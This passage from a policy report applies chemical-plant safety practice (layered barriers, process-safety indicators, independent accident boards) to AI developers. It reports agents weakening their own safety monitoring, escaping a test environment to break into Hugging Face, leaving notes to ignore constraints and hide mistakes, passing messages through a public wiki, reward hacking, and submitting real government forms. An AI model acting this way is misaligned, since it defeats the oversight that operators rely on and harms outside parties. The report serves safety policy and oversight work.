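| Relief system fails | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Accidents a year | 0.00001 (one in 100,000 years) | 0.0025 (one in 400 years) |

The accident is now 250 times more frequent. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault or weakness defeats several barriers at once. Testing the shut-off by itself might not reveal the problem, because it could still fail only one test in ten overall.

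*Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026), co-written by two of the engineers who devised the method, criticizes companies for often picking failure probabilities from a list without checking them. Several companies found that their relief valves failed 0.1% to 2% of the time, but that workers had left a manual valve next to the relief valve closed 1% to 4% of the time, even though it was tagged to stay open. Under the industry's guidebook, companies are therefore supposed to assume a failure probability of 0.1 for such a system until they can prove that it is lower. In the chlorine example, a probability of 0.1 would make the accident ten times more frequent even if the barriers were independent.

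Regulators also reject barriers that are not separate in practice. *HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis* (Chambers, 2016) explains that HSE gives no credit for an operator's response if the operator relies on the same sensor as the control system. Before the 2005 explosion at Buncefield, north of London, fuel depots relied on the same operators to fill tanks and to prevent overfilling. Depots later added an electromechanical barrier. To prevent common-cause failures, HSE recommends different technologies, separate power and other utilities, separate maintenance and physical distance.

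### When the hazard looks for the weak point

LOPA assumes that barriers fail by chance as well as independently. An attacker can wait for a day when the relief valve is stuck, whereas rising pressure in a tank would coincide with a stuck valve only by chance. Someone who had to get past all three chlorine barriers in a single attempt would need 10,000 attempts on average. If they could work on one barrier at a time and keep their progress, they would need only 10 + 10 + 100 = 120. Once they had found a way through, it would probably keep working until somebody noticed and closed it.

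AI makes human attackers more persistent. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen AI-driven attacks increase since September. The NCSC attributes this mainly to the combination of widely available hacking software and cheap, capable models. It found that attackers were exploiting familiar kinds of weaknesses, but making more attempts, faster and at lower cost. That is enough to defeat a barrier that was adequate against a few attempts.

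An attacker can also cause a common-cause failure deliberately. In October 2026, the consultancy Booz Allen tested AI models on industrial equipment in an isolated laboratory. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the models adapted when blocked and met every objective in eight scenarios. At a chemical plant, someone who took over the control computers might disable both the alarm and the automatic shut-off. A purely mechanical relief valve would still open, which is a good reason to follow HSE's advice to mix technologies.

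A model's own behaviour can also undermine a safeguard, with no attacker involved. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had weakened their own safety monitoring. This breaks the rule that a barrier must be independent of the initiating event as well as of the other barriers. Engineers seldom have to think about independence from the initiating event. A chemical parallel would be a leak of corrosive gas that damages the gas detector. Engineers can measure corrosion and buy a resistant detector, but nobody can list everything a general-purpose model might do to a monitor.

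The two cases need different remedies. An outside attacker can switch to another model or target, so the defender has to find and fix weaknesses before the attacker does. But the company running an agent controls what the agent can reach. The water company, for example, could keep the log of its agent's actions on a separate system that the agent has no permission to change. The log would survive whether the agent had misunderstood its instructions or was trying to hide something.

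### Planning for an attacker

Security specialists start from a description of the attacker because they have no reliable failure rate. At a chemical site, they assess who might attack, what the attackers could reach that would do the most harm, and whether the existing defences would stop them. An American programme required high-risk chemical sites to make such an assessment and base a security plan on it from 2007 until 2023, when Congress let the programme lapse.

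Nuclear regulators go further and specify the attacker. A design-basis threat describes the capabilities of insiders and outsiders who might steal nuclear material or sabotage a site, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Design Basis Threat (DBT)*. The operator must show that its defences would hold against that attacker. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Threat Assessment* describes one such threat for sabotage and another for the theft of material that could be used in a weapon.

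Inspectors then test the defences together. In an American exercise, a mock attack force tries to enter a plant's vital area and simulate damage to key safety equipment. The NRC has run these exercises since 1991, at first about once every eight years at each plant. A 2005 law required one at least every three years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities*. In 2007, the NRC revised the threat to include several teams attacking from different directions.

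An AI regulator could do much the same. It might tell developers to assume an attacker has $100,000, six months, the best open-weight model and an accomplice on the staff. Developers would then have to show through mock attacks that this attacker could not steal the weights of an unreleased model. A separate threat statement could assume that the model itself will interfere with any safeguard its permissions allow it to change.

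This approach has drawbacks. A mock attack shows whether the defences held, but it does not produce a yearly risk to compare with HSE's limits. The NRC keeps secret the details of the threat that plants must defend against, so the public cannot judge whether the requirement is demanding enough. American nuclear plants do not have to defend against a foreign army, because that is the government's job. But foreign intelligence services are among the most likely thieves of model weights, so legislators would have to decide how much of the defence against them a private company should provide.

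The description of the attacker also goes out of date. The NRC revised its description in 2007, about 20 months after the law that prompted the change. AI capabilities can change a great deal in less than half that time.

### A test network that stopped holding

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network built by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI then built harder networks. According to its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), two OpenAI models have now beaten the hardest one, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in.

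The network, called Zero Energy, belongs to a fictional company doing sensitive research. AISI built it with a security firm, and the NCSC helped review the design. The models started with a connection to the network but no login for its main systems, and had to gain administrative control of the research computers without human help. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the network took five months to design, build and secure, and that the head of AISI had expected it to hold for much longer.

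| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not show what a member of the public could do with them. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) adds that the network's computers had automated protection, but no people or AI systems responded to the intrusion. One Windows security feature was off for technical reasons, the software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The network was also small and had no cloud services, unlike most companies' networks.

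These conditions limit how far the results apply to real companies, but they do not explain the gap between the models, since GPT-5.6 Sol also had its safeguards off and still failed. As a barrier, the network went from stopping every attack to stopping none, although nobody had weakened it. A barrier's failure probability therefore means little without a description of the attacker.

The result also depends on the test. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation from September 2026, found that the model could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. AISI's network was also hardened, and the same model got through it every time. The two findings can both be right, because the targets differed and AISI's configuration error may have helped the model. But a safety case that relied on the September finding would have needed review in December.

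### Do AI safety techniques fail together?

Developers often defend relying on imperfect safeguards by pointing out that they use several. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) examines whether combining safeguards works for the techniques meant to make a model behave as intended. If ten techniques each fail independently with probability 0.1, all ten fail together once in 10 billion cases. If they always fail in the same circumstances, they all fail together in one case in ten, so using ten is no safer than using one.

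Dung and Mai examine seven techniques against seven conditions that might make them fail. Three of the techniques need few extra resources and fit easily into current training: rewarding answers that people rate highly, rewarding answers that another AI system rates highly, and using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model. Another technique, debate, has two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. Representation engineering finds and adjusts patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty.

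| Condition | Three cheap techniques | Debate | Representation engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities jump suddenly or far exceed human ability | Vulnerable | Vulnerable | Not vulnerable |
| The model learns early to fake good intentions | Vulnerable | Not vulnerable | Vulnerable |
| AI systems collude | Two of the three vulnerable | Vulnerable | Not vulnerable |
| Training on a narrow bad behaviour makes the model behave badly in general | Vulnerable | Vulnerable | Not vulnerable |
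| Checking work is not much easier than doing it | Vulnerable | Vulnerable | Not vulnerable |
| Good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations | Vulnerable | Vulnerable | Vulnerable |
| Developers will not pay for costly safety measures | Not vulnerable | Unclear | Not vulnerable |

The three cheap techniques share five weaknesses, so combining the techniques adds less protection than it seems to. Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better, though both depend on good behaviour carrying over to new situations. Nobody has shown that debate works in a leading model. Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often choose a technique that fails in different circumstances from the others, even over a more reliable one that fails in the same circumstances.

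The table is based on reasoning rather than measured failures, and Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. Two techniques that share a weakness may not always fail together. For some experimental support, Dung and Mai cite 2024 work by Hubinger and colleagues, in which several standard training techniques used together failed to remove a harmful behaviour that the researchers had planted in a model. The analysis also leaves out monitoring, safety tests and limits on access, which Dung and Mai think are promising additions because they work so differently from training.

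Supporters of layered safeguards can reply that an imperfect layer still slows an attacker down and gives the defender a chance to notice. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of attempts to get forbidden cyber assistance, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Suppose an attacker keeps trying, and each refusal has a 20% chance of leading OpenAI to suspend the account. If the attempts are independent, the attacker's chance of succeeding before suspension falls from 78% with the older model to 32% with the newer one, so the newer model's refusals and account suspensions would together stop most such attackers, even though neither is reliable alone.

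This benefit disappears if the layers share a weakness. If the monitoring never recognises the attempts that matter, the attacker can keep trying until one works, and better refusals only delay the attack. The delay helps only if somebody is there to respond. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15 hours to get through Zero Energy, which might have been long enough for a security team to intervene, but the test network had no such team.

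### Which rules still apply

An AI regulator should drop LOPA's multiplication of failure probabilities but keep the rules that engineers must follow before multiplying. The developer would have to identify anything that could disable two safeguards at once, such as a common underlying model or a single administrator's account. Bridges and colleagues allow a company to count a shift of workers only once in each accident scenario, however many tasks they perform. By the same logic, two monitors built on one model would count as one, and a safeguard that a model could switch off would not count as protection against that model.

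Tests would need to use current attackers, because a network that had faced only GPT-5.6 Sol would lose its credit as soon as a more capable attacker was available. OpenAI repeats attacks found in earlier testing to check that they no longer work on its new models. This is sensible but covers only known attacks, so developers also need testers who can use the strongest available models and are free to invent new attacks. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, which gave defenders some warning.

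A barrier should not count as protection until someone has tested it. Bridges and colleagues apply this rule to people as well as equipment, and find that most companies test their instruments but not whether staff respond correctly to critical alarms. A developer that relies on employees to read alerts and suspend dangerous users should run drills, including at night. Developers could still install experimental safeguards under this rule, but could not use them to justify releasing a more capable model until they had evidence that the safeguards worked.

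## Which indicators would warn that an AI developer's safety is slipping?

A safeguard can pass one test and decay before the next. Companies that manage major hazards therefore track indicators, which are regular measurements meant to reveal the decline before it causes an accident. A badly chosen indicator can be worse than none, because it reassures managers who ought to be worried.

### The refinery with a good injury record

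On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. Relief devices opened and sent the hot liquid into a drum whose stack was open to the air. The liquid overflowed and ignited, and the explosions and fire killed 15 people and injured 180.

The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), which investigates chemical accidents, found that BP and the rest of the industry typically judged safety by injuries from slips, trips and falls. According to the CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2022), BP collected some data that could have warned it of problems in the process, but did not use them systematically. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), led by former secretary of state James Baker, reached a similar conclusion. Its central finding, quoted in CBS News' *Independent Report Criticizes BP's Safety*, was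 that BP had mistaken its reduced injury rates for evidence that it was managing the danger of fires and explosions.

The Baker panel also blamed BP's reliance on lagging indicators, which count failures that have already happened. It wanted more leading indicators, which measure how well a company maintains its safeguards. Hopkins (2009), in *Thinking about process safety*, argues instead that BP's injury figures failed as a warning because they measured the wrong hazard, and that a leading indicator of that hazard, such as how many workers wore gloves, would have failed too. Hopkins seems right, because an AI developer that tracks how often its chatbot insults people will learn little about whether its agents can break out of a test environment, even if it gets the figures promptly.

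### Four tiers of events

In 2007, the CSB called for a national standard on indicators. The American Petroleum Institute (API), an industry association, published one, *Recommended Practice 754*, in 2010. It sorts indicators into four tiers. The Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), an engineers' body, gives the details in a matching guide, *Process Safety Metrics Guide for Leading and Lagging Indicators* (2022).

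Tier 1 covers the worst events, such as a fire that costs the company at least $100,000 or a release that puts a neighbour in hospital. Tier 2 covers lesser events, such as a fire costing $20,000. Tier 3 covers challenges to the safeguards. If the pressure in a tank rises until the relief valve opens, that is a tier 3 event even if the valve works, because the plant had to rely on it. Tier 4 measures upkeep. In testimony for API, Keim gave examples such as finishing inspections of safety-critical equipment and completing emergency drills.

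Companies report the first two tiers as a rate per 200,000 working hours, roughly what 100 people work in a year. A refinery with 500 workers and two tier 1 events in a year would have a tier 1 rate of 0.4. API considers these rates suitable for national public reporting, but keeps the other two tiers for use inside each plant. CCPS explains that those two tiers depend too much on the individual site to allow fair comparisons.

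### Two indicators for every barrier

Britain's Health and Safety Executive, in *Developing process safety indicators* (2006), tells companies to work out what could go wrong, identify the systems that should prevent it, and give each critical system one leading and one lagging indicator. The leading indicator tracks whether staff carry out the essential checks, and the lagging indicator records each time the system fails, whether or not anyone was hurt. The company also sets a tolerance for each leading indicator and follows up when the figure falls outside it.

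The pairs below are illustrations, with the chlorine site's gas detectors for comparison.

| Barrier | Leading indicator | Lagging indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Chlorine detectors | Share of detector tests done on time | Leaks that a person noticed before a detector did |
| Monitoring of AI agents | Share of agent activity that the monitor covers | Misbehaviour that someone else found first |
| Isolation of test environments | Share of environments checked before use | Actions that reached a live outside system |

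The two figures are most useful when one looks good and the other looks bad. If a developer monitors all its agents' activity but outsiders keep finding misbehaviour first, its monitoring is missing important problems. If it monitors little of that activity and nobody has found any misbehaviour, the developer may have been lucky or may not have looked.

### Sorting the published AI cases

American agencies have published a simpler scheme for AI. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes this voluntary federal guidance from October 2026, which has two categories. A "control incident" happens when an agent, without instruction, takes significant actions that compromise the limits or human oversight its operator put in place. A "control near-miss" is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident. Actions that an attacker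 directs, for example by hiding instructions in a web page, do not count as control incidents.

The guidance doesn't distinguish harm to outsiders from a breach that stayed within the company, and neither of its two categories covers upkeep. The table below illustrates one way to adapt API's four tiers, with cases from 2026.

| Tier | AI version | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Serious harm outside the company | Possibly the July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, depending on how the scheme defines serious harm |
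| 2 | A lesser unauthorised action that affects outsiders | Claude's visa applications and false police tip; an OpenAI model's payment from somebody else's cryptocurrency wallet |
| 3 | A safeguard challenged or a limit exceeded, with no effect outside | An OpenAI model's notes telling itself to ignore its constraints; an automated grader's attempt to upload fraudulent reports |
| 4 | Upkeep | Evaluations finished before release, overdue fixes, share of agent activity monitored |

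In one test, Anthropic asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a government visa application. The copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. It filed one incomplete application in May and 19 in August, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). The department had processed none of them when Anthropic discovered the problem. In another test, a Claude model told police in Philadelphia that it might have information about a homicide.

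Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by mid-October. In one case, which OpenAI rated "critical", an internal model got around a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. A scheme based on outcomes would probably put this case in tier 2, since the known result was the unauthorised copying of statistics.

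That mismatch is a weakness of tiers based on outcomes. Twenty stray forms are a nuisance, but a model's private instructions to deceive its supervisors could be a sign of something much worse, even though they affect no outsider. CCPS deals with this by telling companies to investigate a near miss based on what it could have caused as well as what it did. An AI scheme would need a second score for potential harm, and developers would have to justify that score without the dispersion models that chemical engineers use.

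### Nineteen out of how many?

OpenAI's figure of 19 cases counts reports, some of which cover many events. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes one report about a model in training that left notes, 27 times, telling its future self to feel no obligation to be subservient. Another report covers notes about concealing mistakes, which OpenAI says appeared "many" times. Anthropic's visa applications could likewise count as one fault, two episodes or 20 submissions.

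The counts also lack a denominator. The 19 cases would mean that roughly one run in 500 went wrong if they came from 10,000 agent runs, but one in five million if they came from 100 million. An OpenAI researcher called the 27 notes relatively infrequent, which may well be true, but readers need the number of training runs to judge. Refineries use employees' working hours as the denominator, which would make little sense for a company whose agents do much of the work. Agent runs, actions or hours would be better, as long as the developer used the same one every time.

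The dates are no easier to interpret. Most of OpenAI's cases happened in May or June, but the company often discovered or disclosed them months later. Its agents may have behaved better after June, or the company may have searched the May and June logs more thoroughly or not yet found the later cases.

Better detection can raise the count of unauthorised actions while safety improves. In the invented figures below, a developer finds six times as many in the second quarter as in the first.

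| | First quarter | Second quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Agent runs | 1 million | 4 million |
| Share monitored | 20% | 100% |
| Unauthorised actions found | 10 | 60 |
| Found per million monitored runs | 50 | 15 |
| Share of planted test cases the monitor caught | 50% | 90% |
| Estimated actions per million runs | 100 | 17 |

The last row divides the number of actions the monitor found by its catch rate. The result suggests that the true rate fell by about 83%, if the monitored runs were typical and the planted cases resembled real ones. The total number of actions still matters to everyone outside the company. At the new rate of 17 per million runs, 10 million runs would produce 170 unauthorised actions, more than the 100 in the first quarter.

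OpenAI's figures are likely to be affected in this way, because it has since extended its monitoring to all reinforcement-learning and evaluation traffic. Reporting rules can have the same effect. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) describes how the White House told developers in October, after Anthropic's disclosure, to report incidents. A rise in reported cases in 2027 would therefore be weak evidence that models were behaving worse.

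The number of alerts is a poor measure of the number of incidents. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* warns customers that an alert means only that someone should review the agent's actions, and that the monitor can miss problems or flag legitimate work.

### What other industries learned about near misses

Safety specialists are interested in near misses because there are so many of them. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, cite a hospital study in which less than 1% of reported incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none. They also cite an estimate that near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events. A hospital that recorded only major harm would miss nearly all its evidence. California's SB 53 has this problem because three of its four kinds of reportable incident require actual harm.

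Wei and Heim reviewed reporting systems in nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They describe each system by seven choices: its goal, who reports to whom, the type of incident, how close the event came to harm, whether reporting is compulsory, whether reporters can stay anonymous, and what happens after a report.

The choice of goal constrains most of the other choices. A regulator that wants to punish companies needs compulsory reports with names attached. One that wants to learn from near misses needs people to volunteer embarrassing facts, which they won't do if they expect a fine. Wei and Heim find that few systems do both, so a country may need two systems.

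American aviation has the best-known learning system. Airline staff send reports to NASA, which does not regulate them, and the aviation regulator cannot, with some exceptions, use the reports to punish anyone. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975. The railways copied it, also with NASA in charge, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined. Wei and Heim suspect AI would be more like rail, because developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share even basic facts about their models.

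### How companies can improve the number without improving safety

A voluntary scheme lets the company choose what to count. OpenAI wrote *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* itself and, as Forlini notes, can leave cases out. It deserves credit for publishing 19 cases that embarrassed it, but if it publishes only five in the next six months, outsiders won't know whether its models behaved better or it disclosed less.

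Legal duties to report incidents help only if the law defines precisely what must be reported. Wei and Heim describe American states that exempted thefts of encrypted data from their reporting laws. Companies then failed to report thefts in which the attacker had also taken the decryption key. In states that closed this gap, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by about 13%.

Industry bodies can also change the definitions for everyone. When API and CCPS revised their thresholds in 2021, they moved outdoor spills of strong acids from tier 1 to tier 2 and stopped counting some milder spills, because such spills tend to do less damage than toxic or flammable releases. But CCPS acknowledges that the change may lower the number of reported events without reducing the amount spilled. The CSB had wanted regulators and environmental groups to help write API's standard, but none sat on the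 drafting committee.

An AI developer can also reduce its number of unauthorised actions by widening its agents' permissions, because an action is unauthorised only if the company has forbidden it. If Anthropic's test had allowed the model to submit forms on live websites, the 20 visa applications would have been mistakes instead of breaches, though the State Department would have received the same forms.

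Even a genuine safety fix can make incident counts misleading. OpenAI has blocked models from the live internet during training and evaluation, and Anthropic has restricted some kinds of access during testing, according to Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). Both companies should now record fewer cases of models interfering with outside websites. That drop would show that the restrictions work, but not that the models had become more trustworthy, and many customers will give them internet access anyway.

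### Do small events predict large ones?

Near misses can warn of disasters only if the two are related. The traditional picture is a triangle with many near misses at the bottom, fewer injuries above them and a few deaths at the top. On this theory, a company that reduces near misses will also reduce deaths.

Whewell (2012), presenting the British offshore regulator's view in *Performance Indicators* at a CSB hearing in Houston, called the accident triangle "largely discredited" for managing fatal accidents. He said it had no relevance to controlling major accident risks, beyond showing one limited aspect of how a company manages safety. Wei and Heim, however, cite research suggesting that reducing near misses can reduce harmful events. CCPS also arranges its tiers in a triangle, but it leaves out events in which the process played no part, such as a fall from a ladder.

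The two views are compatible if small events count as warnings only when they share causes with large ones. Fewer falls at Texas City did nothing to stop a tower from overfilling, but fewer high-level alarms on similar towers might have indicated a lower risk. The visa applications and the police tip happened because models under test could reach live websites, and a serious attack could start the same way. Those cases are therefore a fair warning about intrusions, but they provide no information about whether a model would help someone make a pathogen. A single company-wide total of "AI incidents" would therefore repeat BP's mistake.

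AI adds a difficulty that towers don't have. Forlini reports the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's argument that an automated grader that misses cheating rewards it, which makes cheating more likely next time. Training could thus remove the misbehaviour that graders can see and strengthen the kind they can't, so the developer's tier 3 count would fall while the danger grew.

### Trends within one company

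A regulator could still learn a good deal by tracking one developer over time instead of ranking developers against each other. It would set the definitions and denominators in advance and have the developer recalculate old figures whenever either changed. The developer would also report how many planted cases its monitor caught, so that officials could tell whether a rise in the figures came from better detection or worse behaviour.

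The delay between an incident and the developer's discovery of it is a promising measure. Anthropic's model sent the false police tip in July, and the company noticed in late September. OpenAI discovered the 26 June cryptocurrency payment in September. A regulator should calculate this delay only for events at least, say, six months old, because the only September events known by October are those discovered quickly. It could also track how often outsiders find a problem before the developer does. Forlini describes how OpenAI disclosed that its agents were using a German wiki as a message board only after researchers and journalists had reported it.

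Upkeep figures usually give a clearer signal than serious incidents, because serious incidents are rarer. A developer that averages four tier 2 events a quarter would have a quarter with eight or more about once every five years by chance alone, even if the events were independent. If its overdue safety fixes rose from 5 to 40 over three quarters while it released models faster, an official would have good reason to visit. The official should also be suspicious of a figure that never deviates from its target.

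The Institution of Chemical Engineers cautions that even leading indicators do not predict the future, and it is referring to process plants, where the equipment may stay the same for decades. CCPS trains companies to test whether their own tier 3 and tier 4 figures have "leading value", for instance by checking whether late inspections tend to come before leaks. An AI developer could run the same test on overdue fixes and unauthorised actions. But it might replace its model several times before it had enough data, and a pattern found in one model may not hold for the next.

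## Who should investigate AI accidents and near misses?

Indicators can show that an AI developer's agents are misbehaving more often, but not why. The developer usually investigates the cause itself, so it decides how much outsiders learn. An American chemical company has less control over what outsiders learn after a serious accident, because Congress created a separate agency to investigate.

### An investigator that cannot punish anyone

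The Chemical Safety Board (CSB) investigates accidental releases that kill or seriously injure someone or cause substantial property damage. The President appoints its members and the Senate confirms them. Its staff interview witnesses, review company records, and send samples and equipment to independent laboratories. The board then publishes the causes and recommends changes. The CSB cannot fine a company or write regulations, and nobody has to follow its recommendations.

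This approach is called no-blame investigation because the investigators look for causes and leave guilt to courts and regulators. After the Texas City explosion, OSHA had to establish whether BP had broken its rules, and fined the company more than $21 million. The CSB could look for anything that would have prevented the explosion, whether or not a rule required it. It also criticised OSHA for doing too few thorough inspections of refineries, a conclusion OSHA would have found harder to reach about itself.

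The CSB relies on persuasion, which only partly works. It has issued more than 1,000 recommendations and tracks each one until the board votes to close it. Its call for national safety indicators led to the American Petroleum Institute's standard, but the committee that drafted the standard was not as broad as the CSB wanted.

The board is also small, with a budget of about $14 million a year. Companies reported 495 serious releases to it in the roughly five years to April 2025, about 100 a year, but it has sent investigators to only about 180 incidents since 1998, fewer than seven a year. Its survival is uncertain too. President Trump repeatedly proposed abolishing it in his first-term budgets, but Congress kept funding it. He proposed abolishing it again in his budget request for the 2026 fiscal year.

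*Recommendations for Establishing Process Safety Investigation Boards* (2014), from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers' Center for Chemical Process Safety, advises legislatures to create these boards by statute. A board should have at least five members, and an odd number to avoid tied votes. It needs the power to compel testimony, and no regulator or ministry should control its findings or budget. Before any accident, it should agree with other agencies on how its investigators will get access to the site.

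### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking ability escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. They ran their own code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also entered two other outside environments and part of OpenAI's own network. OpenAI says the agents were trying to complete the test.

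OpenAI received warnings before the Hugging Face breach, according to its technical report of 26 August, summarised in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026). In about late May, an internal team saw agents going online without permission and using an improvised message board. On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted the company to suspicious activity, which staff traced to agents using the message board. The staff on call decided the test did not need to stop.

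The company also found that training may have encouraged the behaviour. Some models had received rewards after exploiting flaws in their environment, including one that copied the answer it was supposed to work out.

OpenAI deserves credit for publishing all this, and for delaying its Astra model while it reviewed its safety practices. It conceded that some early signals could have triggered a faster response. An outside investigator would also have asked whether the staff on call in June knew what their colleagues had seen in May, whether they had the authority to stop the test, and whether a release schedule discouraged them from stopping it. The CSB finds that the root causes of chemical accidents usually lie in how companies manage safety, which is the part managers are least comfortable examining. *Future-Proofing the Cyber Safety Review Board* (DFRLab, 2024) makes a similar point about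 hacked companies, which have to protect their reputation, legal position and shareholders while they investigate.

### Below the reporting threshold

No law required an outside investigation of the breach. California officials said it did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's September 2026 policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. SB 53's definition of a reportable incident mostly requires actual harm, so a break-in that injures nobody can easily fall outside it. OpenAI notified the European authorities, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share the lessons with the rest of the industry.

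An incident report is of limited use if the evidence is gone by the time anyone reads it. LaRoche (2026) argues in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that AI safety laws in California, New York and Illinois require developers to report incidents but don't specify what investigation must follow or what evidence developers must keep. After the Hugging Face breach, Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena, and attorneys general in other states asked it to preserve documents.

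GovAI makes seven recommendations, and each would have changed something in this case.

| GovAI's recommendation | Possible effect in the Hugging Face case |
|---|---|
| Make companies report near misses | OpenAI might have had to report the June alert before the July intrusions |
| Cover training, testing and internal use | The agents were under test, and the model mainly responsible was for internal use only |
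| Require independent investigation of serious events | Outsiders could have examined the decision to continue the test |
| Make it easier to trace agents | Hugging Face might have learned sooner whose agents were in its systems |
| Specify which data developers must preserve | Officials would not have had to ask for it afterwards |
| Pilot safe harbours, which protect companies that report early and candidly | OpenAI could have reported the first sightings at less legal risk |
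| Require plans to fix failures, check that companies carry them out, and share the lessons | Other developers could have checked their own test environments |

The first recommendation must clearly define what to report, or developers will either report every blocked web request or decide that nothing qualifies. The CSB's threshold is a poor model because it also depends on harm. Seveso's rule on quantities is better because it makes a large enough release reportable even if the gas reaches no one. An AI law could require a report whenever an agent leaves a test environment and reaches an outside system without permission, whatever it does there. The board would then investigate only the events that could have ended much worse.

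The law should also specify who receives the report. OpenAI learned in August that its agents had breached an Australian government statistics portal in June. Australia's prime minister said the company did not notify him until 10 September, when it sent its findings to a general government email inbox.

### What an investigator would need from an agent

An investigator would have to collect a lot of evidence to explain why the water company's agent marked an untested chlorine alarm as tested. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) divides the possible causes into three groups. System factors come from how companies built the agent, such as training that rewarded it for closing jobs. Contextual factors come from the situation, such as an offline maintenance database. Cognitive errors are failures in how the agent handled the task, such as reading a blank test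 date as a pass.

The false record looks the same in all three cases, but each cause needs a different remedy, so the investigator needs evidence that can show which cause produced it.

| Evidence | What it could show |
|---|---|
| Activity log, including the model's written reasoning | Whether the agent noticed that nobody had tested the alarm |
| Exact model version and training documents | Whether an update or a badly chosen reward changed its behaviour |
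| Prompts, including standing instructions | Whether anyone told it what to do with untested equipment |
| Tool records | Whether the database returned an error |
| A working copy of the model and its tools | Whether the mistake happens again |

Investigators would need more than a transcript of the agent's actions, because the cause may lie in the model's training. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter its users excessively. OpenAI thought the cause might be a combination of training changes that had each looked beneficial alone. A model's written reasoning can also mislead investigators. Ezell and colleagues cite research in which penalising a model for thinking about cheating taught it to hide the behaviour.

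The evidence is also scattered. The developer has the model and its training records, the start-up has its prompts, and the water company has the database logs. If only frontier developers had a duty to preserve evidence, the investigator could lose the prompts and the logs.

Evidence of an AI accident is easier to lose than physical wreckage, because companies delete logs automatically and replace models every few months. In 2023, Chinese hackers used a stolen Microsoft key to read American officials' email. Microsoft could not prove how they had obtained it, partly because it had not kept the relevant logs. Investigations of AI agents can also start long after the event. OpenAI discovered the cryptocurrency payment of 26 June only in September, so a company that deleted its logs after 30 days would have had no record of the payment left to examine.

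Storing models and logs would not cost much. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 400 billion parameters takes up about 800 gigabytes, which costs $16 a month to store at two cents per gigabyte. If each agent run produced four megabytes of text, the logs of 100 million runs would cost about $8,000 a month. Privacy is a better reason for deleting logs, since customers' logs contain their files and conversations. But privacy hardly applies to a developer's internal tests, where the Hugging Face breach began. The law could require developers to keep test logs for at least a year, and customers' logs for a shorter time unless someone reports an incident.

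A July 2026 House bill would take a first step by creating a duty to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security and to preserve forensic records, including model weights and telemetry (Office of Rep. Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*).

### Bills for an AI investigation board

Proposals for an AI investigator predate the Hugging Face breach. In 2024, Georgetown University's CSET, a research centre, proposed an independent agency to find the root causes of significant AI incidents. America also had a Cyber Safety Review Board, which President Biden created by executive order in 2021. Its 2024 report on the Microsoft intrusion concluded that the company could have prevented it. In January 2025, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed all the board's members while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone networks.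 Stopping the board's work would have been harder if it had been established by statute.

Senator Ed Markey's bill of September 2026 follows the CSB most closely. *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a board of five members with five-year terms, no more than three from one party. The board could subpoena witnesses, employ engineers and forensic experts, and examine near misses and gaps in regulation. It would work separately from enforcement and would not assign legal fault.

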